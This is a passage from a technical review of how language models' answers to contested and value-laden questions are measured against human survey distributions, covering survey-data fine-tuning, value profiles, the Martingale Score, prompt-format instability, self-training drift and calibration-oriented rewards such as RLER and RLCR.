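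The correction improved the match in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average. When the prompt named no group, the score rose from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated percentages and from 64.0 to 84.6 for repeated sampling. One to ten complete human distributions were usually enough to fit the regression.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with what the models know. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of main model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction. A regression that gives every answer an equal share, whatever the model predicted, would produce this pattern. It would score higher than an overconfident model because it is less confident.

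The correction also helped some groups and harmed others. These are average scores for the five main models when they stated percentages:

| Group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Moderate Americans | 83.9 | 87.1 |

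The prompts used for these scores did not name a group, so neither the models nor the regressions could distinguish between regions. Moving the answers closer to opinion in Central Africa could therefore move them away from opinion in Northern Europe. One weak model, OLMo 2 7B, accounts for much of the improvement for Central Africa. Without it, the region's average rises only from 77.6 to 81.7. Few changes for individual groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples.

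### Training on survey distributions

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to match a model's answers to a population's distribution. They suggested training on survey data but were unsure how well the result would carry over to new questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, tested how well such training carries over to new topics, a different survey and new groups.

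Researchers fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. Each prompt contained a question and named one of 22 US groups, such as people living in the South. Training moved the model's probability for each answer towards the share of the group that had chosen it. The researchers then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

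The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.138 on OpinionQA with prompting and 0.094 after training. On the General Social Survey, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Two random samples of the same human respondents would differ by about 0.03, so training closed roughly 40–50% of the gap between the prompted model and that baseline.

Results were almost as good for groups that were missing from training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 closed an average of 44.7% of the gap for four age groups left out of training, compared with 46.7% for the 22 groups included. It also learned to adjust its answers to the group. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers, and the trained model reproduced this pattern even though its training included only two levels. The base model did not reproduce it with prompting alone.

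However, the people in these new groups were already in the training data under other labels. Americans over 65, for example, had been included as Democrats, southerners or college graduates. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can predict opinion in a country it hasn't trained on. Suh and colleagues leave open why the method generalises and when it would fail.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked for side effects as well as benefits. The experiments used one small assistant, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Jo first trained it on 70% of OpinionQA's questions, chosen at random, and used the national share for each answer as the target. (Jo counts 1,506 questions in the dataset. Suh and colleagues count about 500, which they describe as being on contentious topics.)

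The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. It fell to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the 15% of questions Jo had reserved for testing. Adjusting the temperature by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from making the model's probabilities less extreme, without teaching it anything about particular opinions. The rest can't have come from that change, because adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the answers.

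To test generalisation between topics, Jo collected more Pew questions and sorted them into eight topics: COVID-19, the environment, gender, politics, religion, trust in institutions, technology, and the culture around technology. Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The match improved for every pair of topics except one. The largest improvements were on questions about trust, after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture around technology, after training on technology. Jo concludes that generalisation depends on how closely topics are related. The comparison did not include a temperature adjustment, so part of the improvement may again reflect less extreme probabilities. Jo held out no groups or countries, and the model learned only one distribution per question, for the US public as a whole.

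The clearest failures were on questions that didn't ask for opinions. After training on OpinionQA, the model became less accurate and less certain on most topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that the model learned to spread probability over the letters A to D and kept doing so when only one was right. Its free-form replies did not noticeably change.

Training on ProtoQA, the collection of quiz-show questions that Moore and colleagues also used, had almost the opposite effects. Jo trained the model on 10% of the questions and tested it on 80%. The model's answers matched people's somewhat better (the total variation distance fell by 0.07, to 0.67), and its MMLU score rose. But it often left out the punchline of a joke, and it left about one in three short stories unfinished. Jo thinks that training on short answers taught it to stop early. A developer who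 checked only the opinion scores would have missed both problems.

### Describing individuals in words

Even a perfect distribution of a group's views doesn't show which members hold which view. A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that seem to explain one person's answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each profile from some of the person's past ratings. They then fine-tuned a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

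To compare profiles with other descriptions, they measured how much each one reduced the model's prediction error, or loss:

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{no description}} - L_{\text{with description}}$$

Suppose the average loss is 0.60 when the model has no information about a person, 0.50 when it is given their past ratings and 0.53 when it is given a profile based on those ratings. The profile then keeps 70% of the usable information. In the experiment, the best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered US political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgements.

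Demographic descriptions predicted subjective judgements much worse than value profiles did. Age, gender, race and other characteristics together gave little or no significant help in predicting what someone would find hateful or toxic, even though the model had been trained to use them. Demographics beat value profiles only on OpinionQA, because there they included political affiliation. Combining demographics with a value profile usually worked best.

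The model's predictions changed sensibly with the profile. For choosing not to get a vaccine, it assigned a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty and a 94% probability to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good first. The predictions were also well calibrated for ratings by people outside the training data.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by finding a few profiles that best predicted everyone's ratings. Two groups kept 60% of the usable information for toxic conversations and 51% for political opinions, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The political groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, while the toxicity groups mixed people from different demographics. So a few groups can sometimes be enough if researchers choose them by how people answer, though eight groups kept much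 less of the information for hate speech and moral judgements.

The moral judgements are weaker evidence than they look, because each "rater" in that dataset was a value, right or duty rather than a person. The profiles for real people are guesses, since several sets of values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want their values exposed and suggest letting them edit their profiles.

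Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured people's values with a questionnaire instead of guessing them. The questionnaire covers 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tolerance, achievement and power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 varied profiles from a US sample of 959 people and had Llama 3.1 8B answer requests for advice in which values conflicted. They then correlated how important each relevant value was to the person with how strongly the reply expressed it.

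| What the model received | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 |
| All 19 value scores, described in words | 0.292 |
| Values chosen for their relevance to the question | 0.372 |
| The chosen values, plus DPO training for them | 0.522 |

Demographics made almost no difference. A complete profile helped, but a few relevant values helped more. Replies were hardest to adapt for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the assistant's cautious and helpful defaults.

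Language models wrote the scenarios, and GPT-4o mini rated the values in the replies. When people rated some of the replies, selecting relevant values raised their ratings of those values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The ranking of the methods is therefore more convincing than the size of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone received better advice.

### People the surveys miss

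Researchers can compare a model only with people whose answers they have. OpinionQA and the General Social Survey cover only the United States. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and the Wellcome Global Monitor covers more than 140, and many countries are missing from one or both. Ziaei's results come from 12 countries.

Surveys also miss some people within the countries they cover. National surveys usually recruit adults through households, which leaves out children and misses many people who are homeless or live in prisons or nursing homes. Others are chosen but decline to answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues removed refusals from the Pew data and rescaled the remaining answers. This common step treats people who refused as if they would have answered like everyone else.

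Survey results are less reliable for small groups. When Suh and colleagues resampled the respondents in OpinionQA, the distribution of answers moved by 0.043 for people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 0.013 for people over 65. A model could therefore look worse for the less educated group partly because the survey measures their views less precisely. Groups that combine traits, such as young, rural and religious people, are smaller still, and Kambhatla and colleagues did not test any.

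Kambhatla and colleagues add that the wording of a question can change the answers, that people may hide unpopular views, and that opinions change over time. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, so it leaves out anyone who turned 18 after that year. Their models were trained on text written up to 2024 or 2025. If a model's answers differ from the survey's results, the model may be wrong about the public, or public opinion may have changed since 2019.

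## How can miscalibration be detected without an answer key?

A developer can test a model on contested questions without deciding which answers are right. The tests below check whether the model's reasoning drifts towards the view it started with, whether its answers match people's survey answers, and whether its answers stay the same when the question changes form. Only the survey comparison needs human data. None of the researchers discussed here tested a model before and after training on a confidence reward, so their results show what the tests can detect but not how such training affects a model.

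### Reasoning that drifts towards the starting view

Suppose a careful person thinks there is a 60% chance that closing the city centre to cars is the right policy, and is about to read a traffic study. If she expected the study to raise her figure to 70% on average, she should already say 70%. The study may change her mind, but she shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If $b$ is a belief expressed as a probability and $\Delta b$ is the change in it, then for every starting belief $p$

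$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{start}} = p] = 0$$

Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency to move further towards the view one started with while reasoning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure it by fitting a straight line to many questions at once. (This is a different He from the lead author of the work on sharpening.) The line predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

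$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope, where a bar marks an average:

$$M = \hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_{\text{start},i} - \overline{b_{\text{start}}})}{\sum_i (b_{\text{start},i} - \overline{b_{\text{start}}})^2}$$

A made-up example with four questions shows the calculation:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
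|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The starting beliefs average 0.5 and the changes average zero. Multiplying each change by its starting belief's distance from 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.07. The squared distances add up to 0.20, so the score is 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. When a belief starts 10 points higher, its change tends to be 3.5 points higher.

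He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The other two kinds were forecasts of real events and decisions on whether to accept papers at an AI conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of itself. The table gives averages of the paper's individual scores across the six models and three system prompts (standing instructions).

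| Type of question | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions from r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Decisions on papers | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With step-by-step reasoning, all 18 scores on the value questions were positive and statistically significant. The paper gives their average as 0.103, compared with 0.037 for forecasts, and the value questions had the higher score for every combination of model and prompt. (Its average of 0.086 for decisions on papers appears to ignore minus signs; with them, the average is 0.057.)

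These scores describe a single reasoning step, so the drift can build up over several steps. If the slope stayed at 0.103 and each step moved beliefs further from 0.5, a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.66 after five steps.

### How far to trust the Martingale Score

The beliefs in this experiment were estimated by a separate judge, usually GPT-4o, rather than taken from the models' own probabilities. The judge read the reasoning and estimated the probability of Yes after each step. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's estimates with those of three other language models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, though each person judged no more than 20 problems.

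Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. A judge that reacts too weakly to the first argument for Yes will keep raising its estimate as it reads more arguments for Yes, which would produce a positive score. The score may therefore partly measure how slowly a judge recognizes that a text is one-sided. The one-sidedness is still a fault in the text if the model was supposed to weigh both sides.

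Forecasts can be checked because events eventually show which were right. Across the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. He and colleagues describe this as entrenchment harming accuracy, but the evidence is a correlation between setups. They could not demonstrate that correlation for decisions on papers, and it cannot be tested this way on r/ChangeMyView.

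One of the system prompts told the models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have raised the score. In forecasting, it doubled the average for step-by-step reasoning from 0.03 to 0.06. The average rose only from 0.10 to 0.11 on the value questions, and it fell from 0.09 to about zero on papers. A ceiling may explain the fall, since a belief that starts near 0 or 1 has little room to become more extreme. A model can therefore score low even when it has been told to ignore the other side.

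A model can get a reassuring score in other ways. One that never changes its beliefs scores zero, because every change is zero. A model that starts out biased and then updates fairly can also score zero, since the test measures only the changes. If reasoning raises every belief by 10 points whatever its starting value, the slope is again zero, even though the changes are completely predictable. The intercept $\beta_0$ would reveal this last problem, so it is worth reporting along with the slope.

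Random errors in measuring the starting belief also lower the score. If the measured starting belief is too high by chance, the change from it looks too low, which creates a false impression of moderation. Let $V$ be the variance of the true starting beliefs and $N$ the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent of everything else, the measured score is

$$M_{\text{measured}} = \frac{M V - N}{V + N}$$

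In the example with four questions, $V$ is 0.05. Errors of about 10 points make $N$ equal to 0.01 and lower the score from 0.35 to about 0.13. With the same errors, a perfectly rational reasoner would score about −0.17. Such errors can't explain the positive scores on value questions, and may have made them too low.

A high score can also be a false alarm. The martingale property concerns what the reasoner itself expects, and a reasoner that starts out too cautious can improve in a predictable direction. Suppose that 80% of the claims it rates at 0.6 are true, as are 20% of those it rates at 0.4. If it then finds the right answer to every question, its average belief rises to 0.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second. The score is 2, although every change was an improvement. This explanation is less likely for forecasting, where high scores are linked to worse forecasts. For value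 questions, ruling it out would require a standard for the right answer.

The score is probably most useful early in confidence training. As sharpening pushes a model's answers towards 0% or 100%, its beliefs have less room to move, so the score could fall towards zero just as the model becomes most certain. A developer would also need to track how extreme the starting beliefs are.

### Distance from a population's answers

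Comparing the model's answers with a survey can reveal a prejudice that the Martingale Score does not detect. In the city centre example, the model gives 60% Yes and the public gives 40%, so the total variation distance is 0.20.

The model's 60% is an estimate from a limited number of replies. With only ten replies, even a model that matched the public perfectly would show an average distance of 0.12 by chance, and with 100 replies this falls to about 0.04. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) recommends dozens of samples and shows how much the method of collecting answers matters. He gave four assistant models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey and measured the average squared difference between their answers and a country's average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Mistral model compared with the United States, this was 0.022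 when the model reasoned first and its answers were randomly sampled. Changing one setting, so that the model always picked its most likely token, raised it to 0.188. For comparison, it is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

Evaluators need to measure the distance for each group as well as for the whole public. Suppose half of the city's residents live in the centre, where 60% say Yes, and half in the suburbs, where 20% do, so that 40% of the whole city says Yes. The model's 60% is then 0.20 from the city as a whole, 0 from the centre and 0.40 from the suburbs. The overall distance is enough to show that the model is wrong about the city, but the group distances are needed to show that its answer matches opinion in the centre.

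Calibration error, the other common measure, can hide mistakes that cancel out, because it compares only the averages within each bin. On its own, the question about cars gives a gap of 20 points. Adding a second question, on which the model also answers Yes 60% of the time but 80% of the public does, raises the public's average to 60%. The calibration error is then zero, although the model is 20 points off on each question. Total variation distance, averaged over the two questions, remains 0.20.

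A developer can also find out whether a mismatch comes from overconfidence or from the wrong preference. Besides applying one temperature to all questions, Jo used the survey answers to choose the best temperature for each question. If overconfidence were a model's only problem, this should remove most of the Wasserstein distance. It reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.11. The remaining half came from faults that temperature couldn't repair, such as ranking the answers in the wrong order.

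A small distance can still be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every cultural dimension. A country whose real answers lie near the middle would appear well represented, even if the model's answers reflected no information about it. A rule that always chooses the middle option is therefore a useful comparison. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model can match a group's average by giving everyone in it the same answer, so the spread of answers matters too.

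Even a model that matches the distribution of human answers to every question may combine its answers in ways people don't. In surveys, someone who wants a larger role for religion in society is also more likely to hold certain views about family life. Libovický measured such links by correlating the answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated runs for the model, and then calculated the distance between the two sets of correlations. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but was 1.62 for the Mistral model that had come so close to the average American answers. The model's correlations were also much stronger overall, at 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people.

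The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and seeing their earlier answers may have made the later ones more consistent. Still, the result is a reason for caution about methods that reward coherence, since a model's answers can be more coherent than those of the people it is meant to represent. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers should check the correlations between answers as well as how often each answer is chosen.

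For a developer who wants the best-supported moral answer, a large distance on any of these measures shows only that the model and the public disagree.

### The same question in another form

Suppose the model that says Yes 60% of the time to "Should the city close its centre to cars?" also says Yes 60% of the time to "Should the city keep its centre open to cars?" Its support for closure is 60% under the first wording, which is 20 points above the public's, and 40% under the second, which matches the public's. The average is 50%, and the difference suggests that the model tends to say Yes. A developer who used only one wording could report either a serious bias or none.

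*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) states the principle behind this kind of test: a model's answers and option probabilities should stay about the same when a change to the question doesn't affect its meaning. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this holds for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered options and human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either the option's number or its full text.

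The standard deviation of the differences between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of a step between neighbouring options. Changes in format often moved a model's average answer by more than this. Someone who evaluated a model with only one format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural leaning.

People's survey answers also depend on how a question is laid out, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how much the same layout changes would shift human answers to these 180 questions. Their result shows that the effects of format can outweigh national differences in an evaluation, but not that models are less stable than people.

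They also tested preferences the models revealed indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 600 pairs. The five models then rated the letters under different conditions. Having to give reasons first had the largest effect, 0.77, on the preference between long-term and short-term styles. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to applicant or career coach had effects of up to 0.37, and changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects of up to 0.09. Some of these changes could reasonably affect the ratings, since a hiring manager and an applicant might read a letter differently, and reasoning is supposed to be able to change an answer.

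Telling the models to answer as a typical person from a particular country did not make their answers resemble that country's. With an ordinary prompt, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on human answers, it was 1.94 times. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because countries' averages vary less than individual respondents' answers. Even a real Brazilian's answers might be further from Brazil's average than Mexico's average is.

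### Does instability mean that a model has no preferences?

The main evidence for stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which appeared shortly before the work of Khan and colleagues. It had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving an AI model from deletion, and used their choices to estimate a value for each outcome. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, these values correlated strongly across seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They also remained similar when the punctuation, phrasing and option labels changed.

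Both results can be true. A correlation measures whether the ranking of outcomes stays the same, and it doesn't fall if every value shifts by the same amount. If a translation made a model 20 points more likely to say Yes to every survey question, the correlation would be perfect, but the comparison with the public would be very different. Rankings are also easier to preserve when the outcomes differ greatly in importance than when the options are "agree" and "strongly agree".

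*Utility Engineering* also offers a different explanation for order effects. Some models chose the first option in either order, mostly on pairs where they had no clear preference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the models' other choices easier to predict. On this view, a model that always picks option A is indifferent but has no way to answer "neither". This suggests that developers should ask each question in both orders and average the answers before comparing them with a survey.

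Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. They asked about every pair of 11 countries in both directions. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added one, it chose "no preference" every time. They conclude that the format largely created the preference. However, a slight leaning could produce both results, since someone may say they have no preference but still tend to choose one side when forced. A majority-vote reward that allows only Yes or No also forces a choice, so it could turn a slight leaning into a firm verdict.

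A difference between a model's answers in two languages isn't always an error, because the model may treat a question in Arabic as coming from a different population. The fairest test would compare the Arabic answers with surveys of Arabic speakers, as well as with the model's English answers. Khan and colleagues did not vary the language.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed up their work with 12 models and ten questions from international values surveys, all in English. They separated the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt from the variation between 30 versions of the instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

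$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}} + \sigma_{\text{prompts}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds the two kinds of noise, and its denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with enough answers. The question of whether abortion can be justified had the highest median ratio, 1.38.

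The cutoff of 1 is strict because the ratio adds the variation between runs and between prompts directly. If repeated runs vary by 0.3, prompts by 0.6 and models by 0.8, the ratio is 1.13. Independent sources of noise are usually combined by adding their squares and taking the square root, which would give a ratio of 0.84. The denominator measures differences between models rather than countries, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that the test can tell one country's values from another's.

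Tone alone made a large difference for some models. The ten questions place a country on a cultural map with two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one Mistral model 2.4 units on this map, about the distance between some countries. A small Qwen model moved only 0.1 units.

Some models refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out, because counting them as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly stable. A developer should report refusals separately, particularly if they become more common during training.

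Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when the question has an answer key. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the wording changed. The key shows which wordings produced wrong answers. A moral question has no key, so rewording it can show that at least one answer is unreliable, but not which one.

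Nguyen and Ahmad stress that stable answers can still be wrong. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison by Shen and colleagues in which the values measured by three common methods correlated only weakly with what models did in value-laden situations. This matters for self-training because sharpening should make repeated answers more consistent. A model that learns to say Yes regardless of the wording passes the stability test more easily than one that reflects a divided public.

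### What to watch during self-training

In the mathematics experiments on sharpening, the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. On contested questions, a survey can replace the accuracy score. The table applies this to the earlier calculation, in which full training steps with $\beta = 1$ move a model away from a public that says Yes 40% of the time. The average reward is calculated on the assumption that Yes wins every vote.

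| Full steps | Average reward | Distance from the public | Chance that ten replies contain no No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 72% |

A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement, and agreement between repeated answers would improve too. The warning signs are that the distance grows as the reward rises and that the answer most of the public holds disappears.

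To see this in a real training run, the developer would need to choose the survey questions, groups and wordings before training starts and repeat the same test on saved copies of the model. Some questions should be kept out of training to show whether the change spreads. The test should also include questions used in training, because training on a small set can make those answers unanimous while leaving others intact. The Model Collapse Step, which marks when a model's votes have become almost entirely wrong, would need a similar substitute for its answer key.

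Minority answers need their own measure because a model can stop giving them without scoring any lower on matching the majority. One question Jo used was how high a priority the US government should give to spending more on education. In the survey, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. A model that always answered "a top priority" would match the most common answer but never give the answers of the other respondents, who made up about 46%.

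A simple measure is to count the answers that at least, say, 10% of a group hold but that never appear in 100 of the model's replies. An answer with a 3% probability would appear at least once about 95% of the time, so a missing answer has probably fallen below that level. If the count rises along with the reward, the model is losing views that people hold. Since post-trained models can often estimate opinion better than they reproduce it, the developer should also ask the model what share of people hold each view. If those estimates drift too, training has damaged the model's knowledge of public opinion.

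## What corrects miscalibration on value-laden tasks?

If a model's answers move away from the public's, a developer can change the reward, compare the model with a distribution of answers instead of a single answer, or exclude divisive questions from confidence training. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on survey questions, but in the studies below they don't try to repair a model that has already trained on its own confidence about contested issues.

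### Pooling the votes of two models

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, try to improve the reward while still doing without an answer key. They start from the problem that a majority-vote reward is at its worst when the model is confidently wrong, and they measure it in three ways:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*| \qquad \rho_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i| \qquad \rho_{\text{sym}} = \frac{FN}{FP} - \frac{c}{1-c}$$

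$r_i$ is the reward that answer $i$ received, $r_i^*$ is the reward it would have received from an answer key, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward it would have received from the model's own samples. $FP$ is the average undeserved reward, $FN$ is the average reward wrongly withheld, and $c$ is the share of correct answers.

In the earlier arithmetic problem, a model answered 12 six times and 15 four times. The noise is 0 if 12 is right and 1 if 15 is right, because in the second case all ten rewards are wrong. The self-feedback measure $\rho_{\text{self}}$ is 1 either way, since the reward comes entirely from the model's own votes. The symmetry measure $\rho_{\text{sym}}$ is negative when the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

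Rewarding wrong answers does the most damage. On artificial arithmetic problems, Tan and colleagues used the answer key to correct some of the majority-vote rewards during training. Accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections. Restoring all the wrongly withheld rewards raised it to 74.8%. Removing only 30% of the undeserved rewards raised it to 75.4%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%.

Their method, RLER, trains two copies of a model on different questions from the same dataset. Both copies answer each question, and the software pools their answers. The reward mixes an answer's share of the pool, $\bar p(y_i)$, with the usual majority-vote reward:

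$$r_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p(y_i) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = \text{majority}]$$

The weight $\alpha$ estimates how confident the pool is in its majority answer. When $\alpha$ is low, the software also trains on fewer of the majority's answers. At the end, the software merges the two copies into one model.

The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers was right.

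| Training | Average accuracy | One of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Intuitor | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The best competing method without an answer key reached 35.3%. RLER also preserved more of the correct answers that the original model occasionally found. But on the artificial arithmetic problems, the best version reached 71.5%, far below the 93.2% from training with a key. On MMLU-Pro, the knowledge benchmark, RLER scored 55.1%, compared with 54.8% for the best competing method and 56.4% for training with a key. Two copies need about twice the memory, though Tan and colleagues estimate that RLER uses slightly less computation than ordinary self-training.

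The experiments with RLER did not include questions of value, and there is reason to doubt it would help with them, because both copies start from the same weights and so share any leaning from pretraining. Suppose each copy says Yes to closing the city centre 60% of the time and is equally sure of its Yes and No answers. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6, and each Yes gets a reward of 0.84 and each No a reward of 0.16. After GRPO rescales them, these rewards give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Training on fewer of the Yes answers may slow the drift towards Yes but doesn't reverse it.

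Models from different developers would differ more, but their pooled vote would still reflect the developers' data and choices. A developer also couldn't properly measure the improvement on contested questions, because two of the three measures need an answer key. The third, $\rho_{\text{self}}$, can show that the reward repeats the model's own opinion, but not whether that opinion is wrong.

In programming, an outside check solves this problem, because a program that crashes does so regardless of what a model expected. Parts of the question about cars can be checked in a similar way. A city can close its centre to cars for a year and measure the traffic and air quality, but no measurement settles how much cleaner air is worth to a shopkeeper who loses customers. A second language model can judge the answer, but it has its own biases. The nearest outside check is to ask people, which gives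 a distribution of answers.

### Rewards that favour an honest probability

The Brier score shows why the choice of reward matters. The table compares four possible probabilities of Yes for the earlier example of a city where 40% of the public says Yes. The third column is the average reward if the model earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen resident and 0 otherwise. The last column is the average reward from a vote among many of the model's own samples.

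| Model's probability of Yes | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Reward for matching a resident | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Only the Brier score is best when the model gives a probability of 0.40. The majority-vote reward favours certainty, whether the answer is Yes or No. Replacing the model's votes with human answers isn't enough to fix this, because a reward of 1 for matching a resident's answer and 0 otherwise is highest when the model always says No. *SanSi* (2026) notes that such a reward trains the model's answer but not its probability.

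The paper's remedy is to subtract the probability that the model gave to its answer. If $c_a$ is 1 when answer $a$ matches and 0 when it doesn't, and $p_a$ is the model's probability for it, the reward is

$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

When the model answers Yes 60% of the time, a sampled Yes earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and a sampled No earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training makes No more likely. At 40% Yes, both averages are zero and the model stays at 40%. The expected update is proportional to the gradient of the Brier score. In three runs on questions with a correct option, *SanSi* reports lower calibration error with this reward (0.064 to 0.093) than with ordinary supervised training (0.079 to 0.100), and about the same accuracy.

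*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the target is already known, because training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. A developer who has the survey results could therefore adjust the model's probabilities directly, much as Suh and colleagues did with their survey data. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model has to reason before it answers, or when each resident answers only one question.

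A proper scoring rule also needs outcomes from outside the model. If the developer scores the 60% model against the majority vote of many of its own answers, Yes counts as right every time. The penalty is then 0.16 for reporting 60% and zero for reporting 100%, so the rule trains the model to report certainty instead of correcting it.

### Confidence that the model states in words

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply a scoring rule to a confidence figure that the model writes after its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence:

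$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The model provably maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. If that chance is $p$, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers require combining several passages, its calibration error was 0.37 with an ordinary correctness reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% against 62.1%). On mathematics, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other datasets, the error was 0.40 in the original model, 0.46 after the ordinary reward and 0.21 after RLCR.

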